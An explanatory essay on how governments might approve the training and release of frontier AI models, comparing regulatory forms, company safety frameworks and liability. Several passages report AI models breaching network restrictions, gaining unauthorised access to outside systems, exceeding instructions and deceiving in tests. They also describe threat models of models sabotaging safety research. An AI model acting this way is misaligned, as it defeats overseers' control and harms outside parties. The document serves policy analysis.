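# Government involvement in approving high-risk frontier AI training and release

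## Which decisions are at stake, and what does it mean to involve the government?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced existing models. "General-purpose" means a single model can write prose, produce software, answer scientific questions and, with the right tools, operate a computer. Few companies build such models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries.

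The company that builds a frontier model has usually decided whether to train it, when to start using it and who else may have access to it. Public bodies now take part in some of those decisions. People who want them to do more disagree both about which decision the government should take part in and about how much say it should have.

### What makes a decision high-risk

A decision is high-risk here if getting it wrong could contribute to a catastrophe. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out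 a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

The worry about biological weapons is that a model could guide an untrained person through steps that used to require an expert. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because the developers' tests could not rule this out. The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders also want this capability, which complicates any decision to withhold it.

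Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Automated AI research, the use of models to design, train and test their successors, is a danger partly because it could lead to loss of control. A misaligned or compromised model doing this work could manipulate safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the next model's training data, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026). If models come to do all of the research, the result may be what *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, calls recursive self-improvement, in which capabilities might grow explosively.

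Official lists of these dangers differ. California's SB 53 has no separate category for automated AI research. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), selects the models it covers by their cyber capabilities alone. A model with alarming biological skills but unremarkable hacking skills could therefore pose a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and fall outside the federal scheme. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) argues more generally that whoever sets the criteria at the start determines how much risk counts as acceptable.

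### One model, six decisions

Suppose a company is planning a new frontier model, and call it Heron.

The first decision is whether to begin the training run, the computation that will produce Heron. At this stage the company knows its budget, data and design. It can also predict fairly well how low Heron's average error will be on the text it learns from, because that error falls in a regular way as computation grows. Individual capabilities are harder to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, explains that simple extrapolation fails because some capabilities appear abruptly. Training smaller models first helps somewhat. So the company may have a good idea of how capable Heron will be overall but little idea whether it could help someone make a pathogen. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI,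 an NPT for AI*, gives this uncertainty as the reason governments fall back on compute thresholds, amounts of training computation above which a rule applies. The decision can still be fully reversed at this stage. If the company cancelled, it would lose some planning work and perhaps some money for chips it has reserved.

Once training starts, the company keeps deciding to continue, if only by default. The main phase takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The company saves partly trained copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can test them, so the evidence improves as the run goes on. The forecasts remain uncertain, since two runs that differ only in their random starting point can turn out differently. The company can pause, go back to an earlier checkpoint or delete them all. It cannot recover the chip time it has used, and a thief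 could copy any checkpoint it keeps.

Internal deployment, the company's own use of Heron, may begin long before anyone outside has access. It often has no clear start, because engineers try a checkpoint on some code, find it useful and keep using it. Kwon and Casper write in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and may let a model read private code or launch training runs. Internal use can be very valuable to the business. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, as Charnock and colleagues note. By this stage the company knows a lot about Heron from tests and daily use, but outsiders may not know it exists. The company can switch Heron off, but the code Heron wrote and the training data it generated will remain, possibly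 as part of the next model.

Harm to outsiders can also occur before any release. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models being tested had gained access to other organisations' computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic's models gained unauthorised 'real-world' access during testing* (2026). A rule that applies only to release would take effect too late to prevent such an accident.

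A limited release gives Heron to selected customers or partners. Anthropic released Mythos 5 this way, to a small group of approved partners. The company learns how Heron behaves when others use it. It can revoke each user's access individually, but users keep whatever they have already built or discovered with Heron.

General release opens Heron to the public through a product or a programming interface that the company can still withdraw. The company knows less about what it is releasing than it would like, because tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Models have also become better at distinguishing a test from real use. After release the company can watch for abuse, block users, patch safeguards or take Heron down. But competitors can train a smaller model on Heron's answers,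 a technique called distillation, and keep some of its abilities even after Heron is withdrawn.

Open-weight release means publishing Heron's parameters, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes such releases as one-directional, because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the company can no longer control access, see how people use the model or roll it back. Users can train the safeguards away and share the altered copy. Because copies cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

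Publication also has benefits. Independent researchers can check the company's claims, hospitals and banks can run the model without sending their data elsewhere, and a few firms have less control over the market. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models take so much computing power to run and modify that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

Companies need not take these steps in order. A company that publishes Heron's weights on the day it finishes testing skips two stages in which it might have learned more while it could still reverse its decision.

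### From notification to a ban

A government can be involved at any of the six points, with more or less power. The examples below show forms of involvement in Heron's general release, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of involvement | Who decides whether Heron goes on general release | If the public body says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The company, which must tell the public body | The release goes ahead |
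| Consultation | The company, after asking for the public body's view | The release goes ahead without advice |
| Pre-release review | The company, after the public body has examined Heron, unless the law adds a power to stop the release | The release normally goes ahead when the review period ends |
| Stop order | The company, unless the public body orders a halt | The release goes ahead |
| Approval, also called licensing | The public body | Heron stays unreleased |
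| Ban | The legislature, beforehand, for every model of that kind | Heron stays unreleased |

The right-hand column matters because a shortage of staff has opposite effects under the two powers. An agency with a stop order has to notice Heron, gather evidence and act. If it has too few staff to do so, Heron is released unexamined. If the same agency had to approve Heron first, the release would have to wait, however safe Heron was. A law could reduce this difference, for instance by treating an application as granted if the agency has not replied within 60 days.

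A stop order that arrives a day late can still end internal deployment, a limited release or a general release, but it achieves very little once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights. For open-weight release, the only effective powers are those that a public body can use before the release.

SB 53 is mostly a notification law. A large developer must publish a report on a new frontier model, including a summary of its risk assessments, before or when it deploys the model. It must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The company does not have to wait for a response from the state before proceeding. The statute defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so Heron's internal deployment would not trigger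 the public report. The company would instead send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use, generally every three months. Singer and colleagues describe the approach as trusting companies to manage the risk while public bodies verify their claims, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

Executive Order 14409 provides for voluntary pre-release review. A developer may give the federal government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. That limited release may come well before the public launch. The order also states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting.

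A voluntary review can be stricter in practice than on paper. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes a process that relied on government pressure in its first two months, with no published criteria or fixed timelines. In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. That label seems fair to the extent that companies expect to suffer for going ahead without approval. If Heron's developer expected that, it would wait for an answer, and the voluntary review would work like required approval, but without the deadlines or appeals that a licensing statute could provide.

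*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers licences for training models, releasing their weights and offering access through a programming interface. It compares these with the way US agencies certify aircraft, approve medicines and license nuclear plants. The applicant would usually submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the scheme that Belfield sketches, developers might at first only have to give notice of a training run, then later have to assess its risks, and eventually need approval for it, with a separate approval step at release. If Heron's results were unconvincing at that step, the regulator could ask for more tests, further training or tighter safeguards instead of refusing release.

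### Which public body?

"The government" is a loose term for several bodies that can do quite different things.

A legislature makes general rules. It can impose a ban, create and fund a licensing agency, and decide what happens if the agency doesn't respond to an application. It is poorly placed to test Heron in the weeks before a launch, but it can require the executive to inform it of the decision. For example, a report-and-wait rule requires the executive to notify the legislature of a decision and wait a set time before acting on it. Some proposals require less. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a US bill that De Mooy mentions, would have the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders after it receives a report of a serious incident.

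Executive agencies can deal with individual models by employing specialists, running tests and, if a statute allows it, issuing licences or stop orders. The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, access to unreleased versions of their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found ways around these safeguards and that the companies used the findings to strengthen them. An agency can therefore help improve safeguards without the power to refuse approval. Private auditors known as independent verification organisations could also do some of the checking, under a government licence to examine developers' safety claims.

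An intelligence agency has secret information about what hostile states and criminals can already do, which helps it judge how much Heron would add. Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmarking process to determine which models the scheme covers. But outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning. Conner observed that in mid-October 2026 the government had still not published the framework, and that it was unclear which models fell under it.

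Courts can act only when someone brings a case, so a judge cannot open an inquiry into Heron on their own initiative. Once there is a case, a judge can penalise a company that broke a rule, award damages to people it harmed, forbid a release if the law provides grounds, or strike down an order that an agency had no authority to give. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General may sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

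State authorities can require a good deal of companies within their jurisdiction, as California has, but federal law can displace those requirements, and SB 53 expressly gives way when that happens. Cities and counties have less room to act. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a Californian city could not have its own say over Heron on those grounds.

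## How do AI companies make these decisions on their own?

The leading developers have each published a safety framework that lists the dangerous capabilities staff will test for, sets a threshold for each, and describes the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Many people inside a company examine a model before its release, but very few can block the release.

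### From test results to a decision

If OpenAI were building Heron, its staff would first run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report would go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) describes as a cross-functional body that makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group would judge whether Heron had reached a "High" or a "Critical" threshold. A model at High significantly increases existing risks of severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical could create an unprecedented kind of threat and needs safeguards during development as well. The group could then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards.

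OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The company's leadership also appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and can decide without the group. The board of directors may reverse a decision.

Anthropic makes the decision at a similar level. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in February, internal experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They tell the board afterwards. They need its explicit approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models already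 pose similar risks. If Heron came out between two reports, Anthropic would publish a shorter discussion of any significant increase in capability.

These frameworks are no longer entirely voluntary. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet that duty and the corresponding European one. OpenAI must publish any material change to this document, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Both companies therefore keep their more ambitious promises in other documents, which they wrote for their own purposes and can revise without anyone's permission. Ziosi and colleagues write that developers' safety practices often depart from the risk management standards established in other industries.

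### What directors owe, and to whom

The board's duties depend on the kind of company. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe duties of care and loyalty to the corporation and its shareholders. They can hold back a dangerous model if they can defend doing so as good for the business in the long run, for example because a disaster would hurt the company. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not normally second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with reasonable information and without a conflict of interest, so company law rarely forces or prevents a release.

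Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's main business has been one since October 2025. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This gives directors more freedom to turn down profitable risks, but outsiders have almost no way to make them do so. Only shareholders with a substantial stake (generally 2% of the shares) can sue to enforce the balance, and a large investor has less reason to sue than someone who thinks Heron is too dangerous to release.

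Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this weakness. According to the company's 2023 description, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect and remove some of its directors, a share that grows over time to a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust does not ordinarily approve models, but when the board has to approve a Risk Report because of the argument about competitors, the trust must approve it too. In April 2026 the company also let the trust request outside review of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's version history (2026). The trust's greatest power is still electing and removing directors, which is a slow way to influence an imminent launch.

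OpenAI relies on a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee. The company created it in May 2024 and later made it an independent oversight body under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI says its leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases.

The committee's powers now rest partly on agreements with two state attorneys general. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American attorneys general supervise charities in their states, so OpenAI had to satisfy those of Delaware and California when it wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation. In October 2025 Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding, both with conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can still appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and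 security questions, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation usually weigh the mission against shareholders' returns. The committee stays with the foundation and can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's own thresholds would allow the release.

The agreements in effect protect a private committee's power to stop a release, but they give neither attorney general a part in the decision. OpenAI does not need their approval to release Heron, and the agreements set no waiting period before a launch. If OpenAI broke the conditions, for instance by abolishing the committee, an attorney general could go to court, but the case would be about OpenAI's governance rather than Heron's safety.

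### The limited release of Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not offer the model to the public. The company had found that Mythos was exceptionally good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. Mythos had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology and cybersecurity firms so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. The company named the programme Project Glasswing and committed $100 million to it.

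Anthropic briefed US and UK officials and published a 244-page system card, a document that describes a model's capabilities and test results, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Piracy Monitor's *AI Platforms* quotes a company statement describing "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's uses in attack and defence. This is at least notification, and perhaps consultation if officials gave advice, but Anthropic still made the decision.

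Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos to security researchers drew considerable praise. The software developer Simon Willison thought it was justified (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) called the process public-spirited. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* also welcomed the outcome but objected to the process, arguing that no regulator could have demanded the restriction and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model widely. The export control order against Anthropic showed within months that the second claim was too strong. But in April no official had a duty to examine Mythos, and no law set a standard for the company to meet.

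Anthropic's own policy did not clearly set one either. The February version lists four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems, and one for automated research. None is specifically about hacking. The restriction therefore seems to have depended more on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders than on an existing rule. This flexibility worked well here because the policy had not singled out the danger. It also means different executives could have released the model without breaking a rule in the policy.

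Just Security noted reports later that month that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos despite the restriction. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* says Anthropic released a version of the model to the public several months later.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the 24 February 2026 version of its safety policy, six weeks before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise, which was to pause if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. The original policy required stricter sets of safeguards, called AI Safety Levels, for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the 2023 wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if progress outran safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* confirms that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

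Anthropic said its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

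Politics was another reason. Anthropic had hoped that when models reached dangerous thresholds, its evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it said, governments had moved slowly and come to care more about competitiveness and growth.

The last reason was that a single company might not be able to meet the requirements at the higher levels. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. Anthropic might then lose its ability to do safety research while the world became no safer.

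The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. The first is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. Neither promise applies in a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is the situation Anthropic said it was worried about. The company later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, though this does not commit it to pausing.

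Critics replied that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers took this view and some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview with *TIME*, saying that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

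Kaplan's argument is a good one, but it could have been made in 2023. Anthropic says it recognised then that it probably could not meet the highest requirements alone, and hoped that governments would be coordinating by the time they mattered. The promise depended partly on governments acting in time, and they did not. Changing the policy openly, before reaching the higher levels, was better than quietly ignoring it later. Even so, the critics are right that outsiders could not rely on the promise. A commitment to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic's board was able to remove this one before it had ever forced the company to stop.

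OpenAI's framework has a similar escape clause. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI publicly discloses the change, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, a model it was developing, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it paused some work on its models. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had insisted days earlier that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework and adding monitoring that used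 about 20% more computing power. OpenAI had disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra did meet the Critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards. It released the model that month.

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions and telling users accurately what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in some tests the model continued a project without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It also showed more deceptive behaviour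 than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

These are failures of alignment, meaning the model did not reliably do what people intended. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and respecting limits. OpenAI wanted the model to keep going when a task became difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra was better at this than earlier models, but a persistent model can also ignore limits. Deciding how much of that risk to accept in exchange for persistence takes judgement as well as measurement.

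The decision is good evidence that a company can hold back a valuable product because of its own tests, but weaker evidence of what the company would do under more pressure. GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so OpenAI still had a leading model while it postponed an improvement. The company also had reasons to look careful. It was preparing to go public, it had just disclosed further incidents, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the following day. Outsiders cannot tell how much any of this affected the decision.

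Some experts welcomed the decision but still wanted outside checks on future ones. KBC reports that Tony Cohn of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, said independent, government-approved regulators should monitor and verify safety.

OpenAI has since described its internal checks in more detail in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. OpenAI had already introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra that could block internal use. On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training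 in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration for now.

### How an agency's decision would differ

If a US agency had decided these cases under a statute that required its approval, the main differences would be who could question the decision and who could change the rules behind it.

| Question | The company | A US agency acting under a statute |
|---|---|---|
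| Who can see the reasons? | Directors and many staff; the public sees what the company chooses or has to publish | The applicant and a reviewing court; the public usually sees a version without trade secrets or classified material |
| Who can appeal? | Nobody outside, although staff can report a breach of policy | The applicant, and sometimes other people whom the decision harms |
| Who can remove the decision-maker? | The board, whose members answer to shareholders, a trust or a foundation | Usually the president, or Congress by impeachment |
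| How easily can the rule change? | The company can change it in days | Congress must amend a statute; an agency usually takes months or years to change a regulation |

Companies sometimes explain their decisions at length, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Anthropic also shares unredacted Risk Reports with most of its staff, who may notice if the public version is misleading. But each company decides how much to explain. The public learned why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly from a few remarks by Jain and press reports about the tests. A government agency, by contrast, has to give reasons that a court can compare with the evidence the agency had.

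The court would review whether the agency had followed the law and reasoned adequately, not whether Heron was safe, and it could send a bad decision back. This protects an applicant against refusal better than it protects the public against inaction, because American courts rarely order an agency to issue a stop order it has chosen not to issue. Still, a company that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing had no appeal and could only ask Anthropic again.

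Removing a chief executive can be harder than the formal rules suggest. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and investors pressed for his return. A president can dismiss most senior officials more easily, and voters can vote the president out. That makes an agency more accountable to the public than a company is, but also more exposed to the president's changing priorities.

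Companies and government agencies differ most in how they change their rules. Anthropic's policy went through eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, four of them in the last four months. Many of the changes were minor or clarified the policy, some strengthened outside checks, and others weakened the policy. In May 2025, the month it first activated its stricter safeguards, Anthropic also narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. To relax a regulation, an agency would normally have to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court.

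Government rules are stable only when they are in statutes or regulations. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded it. The 2026 federal review scheme also rests on an executive order. A public body working under such an order may explain its decisions less than a company does.

Companies can respond to problems much faster than a government agency. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a way around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluations and some other uses of its most powerful models until it had taken further precautions. An agency would struggle to act that fast unless it had staff on site with the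 authority to act immediately.

Companies also know their models better than anyone else. Their staff can inspect every checkpoint, read the model's written reasoning, rerun a failed test with one change and see how the model behaves over months of daily work. OpenAI uses teams of its strongest models to attack its own containment systems. A company can also fit its response to the problem, with a limited release, extra monitoring or another round of training, while an agency might have to either approve or reject the model.

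A company with this access may still fail to use it in time. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from test agents in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test transcripts only after OpenAI disclosed what had happened, and found incidents that it had missed.

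In September both companies promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. That could remove much of the gap in knowledge, but it would not by itself change who decides. At most laboratories, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, an outsider can "ask, warn or publish" but cannot stop anything.

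## Why might the decision not be left to the company?

The most common argument for involving someone else in the decision is that a company releasing a frontier model keeps much of the profit, while other people may bear most of the harm if something goes wrong. Other arguments are that several companies can each release a dangerous model on their own, that they compete with one another, and that nobody elected them. These arguments support somewhat different kinds of government involvement.

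### The company bears only part of the harm

Suppose releasing Heron would earn its developer $10 billion and bring everyone else $5 billion in benefits, such as cheaper software and faster medical research. Suppose the release also has a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is 0.2% of $10 trillion, or $20 billion. This exceeds the total benefit of $15 billion, so society would be better off without the release.

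The developer's own calculation is different. If the company has $500 billion to lose, its expected loss is 0.2% of that, or $1 billion. It expects to gain $10 billion, so it goes ahead. It would go ahead at any risk below 2%, whereas society should refuse at any risk above 0.15%.

The company would also spend too little on making Heron safer. If $3 billion of extra testing and safeguards halved the risk, society's expected loss would fall by $10 billion, and releasing Heron would become worthwhile. But the company's own expected loss would fall by only $500 million. A company that cared only about profit therefore wouldn't pay for the work, though a regulator could require it.

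This argument assumes that the possible harm is much larger than the company could pay for. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. But the survey counted financial losses of $100 billion as catastrophic, an amount the largest developers might be able to pay, and it did not estimate the risk from any single release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that a swarm of rogue AI agents could do "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet*. If Heron could do at most $500 billion of damage, the expected harm would be only $1 billion, and the release would be well worth the risk. The argument is therefore strongest for the largest and rarest disasters,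 whose probability is also the hardest to estimate.

It also assumes that the company mostly ignores harm to other people. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos suggests that companies do care about such harm to some extent. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) represents this concern as the share of the total harm that a laboratory takes into account. Heron's developer counts 5%, because it has $500 billion to lose out of the $10 trillion total. It would refuse to release the model only if it counted more than 50%. Some executives might do that, but it is a lot to rely on.

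A good objection is that withholding Heron may not prevent the harm. People who want to misuse it might steal it, train a copy on its answers or use a similar model from another company. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated attackers need about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute for a restricted model, while ordinary defenders, such as open-source maintainers, need about 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers would have a substitute but only 50% of the defenders would, so restriction would have left the defenders further behind.

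These rates are assumptions, and they leave out opportunistic criminals, who have few substitutes and would gain almost the full benefit of a release. Commey concludes that any of four policies, from controlled access to a nearly unrestricted open-weight release, could be best depending on the numbers.

The objection has some force in practice. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model for practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Blocking gpt-oss-120b would probably have kept little dangerous knowledge out of circulation. The objection is much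 weaker for a model well ahead of the others, as Mythos seemed to be. A public body would need to assess what a release adds to what people can already get from other models.

### Could lawsuits do the job instead?

A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful, even if no official reviews its model. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between making companies pay afterwards and regulating them in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

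A year earlier, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, had put most of this into mathematics. A company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident causing harm *h*. The socially best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. But the company has assets of only *y*, and victims will sue with probability *q*, so it minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*. In Heron's case, *h* is $10 trillion and *y* is $500 billion. With a 50% chance of a lawsuit, the company would behave as though the catastrophe cost $250 billion, a fortieth of the true figure.

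Regulation is also imperfect in this model, because the regulator can't see how much harm each company might do. It therefore sets a single standard, which is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Regulation is still better than liability if the chance of a lawsuit or the company's assets are low enough. Liability alone is best when victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full. In many cases between these extremes, society does best by using both.

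The clearest reason to regulate frontier AI in advance is that no company could pay for the worst disasters. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive news site. That is a fifth of the harm in the Heron example, and the shares would presumably be worth far less after a catastrophe. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. For lesser disasters, insurance helps only partly. Shavell (2005) explains in *Liability for Accidents* that someone with $10,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability is mostly paying to cover losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Companies therefore tend to buy too little cover unless the law requires more.

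Whether victims would sue depends on the harm. If an AI agent broke into a company's computers, the records might show who was running it. If a terrorist used a model to help make a pathogen, investigators might never find out which model it was, especially if the terrorist had run a modified open-weight copy at home. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace.

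One argument for liability is that the developer knows its model best. A court that holds companies liable whether or not they were careless only has to measure the harm that occurred, while an agency has to predict it. But a government may have secret intelligence that the developer lacks. Shavell's 1983 paper finds that when a regulator has private information of this kind, regulation can correct for companies that underestimate the danger. Frontier developers are also few enough that an agency could examine each model separately instead of applying one standard to all.

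Liability is cheaper to run than an approval agency when accidents are rare, because courts get involved only after someone has suffered harm, while an agency has to review safe models too. The agency's salaries would be tiny compared with the $20 billion of expected harm from Heron, but delays could be expensive. Blocking Heron would save society an expected $5 billion. If the agency also delayed 20 harmless models at a cost of $300 million each, the delays would cost $6 billion, and society would be better off without the agency.

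On balance, Shavell's conditions support regulating frontier models in advance when the danger is a catastrophe, and relying more on liability when the company could pay for the damage. They don't support approval alone. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that neither approval nor compulsory testing alone produced the best outcome for society. When testing was cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability came close, even if developers couldn't pay for all the harm. A law that shielded approved models from lawsuits would remove the liability part of that combination.

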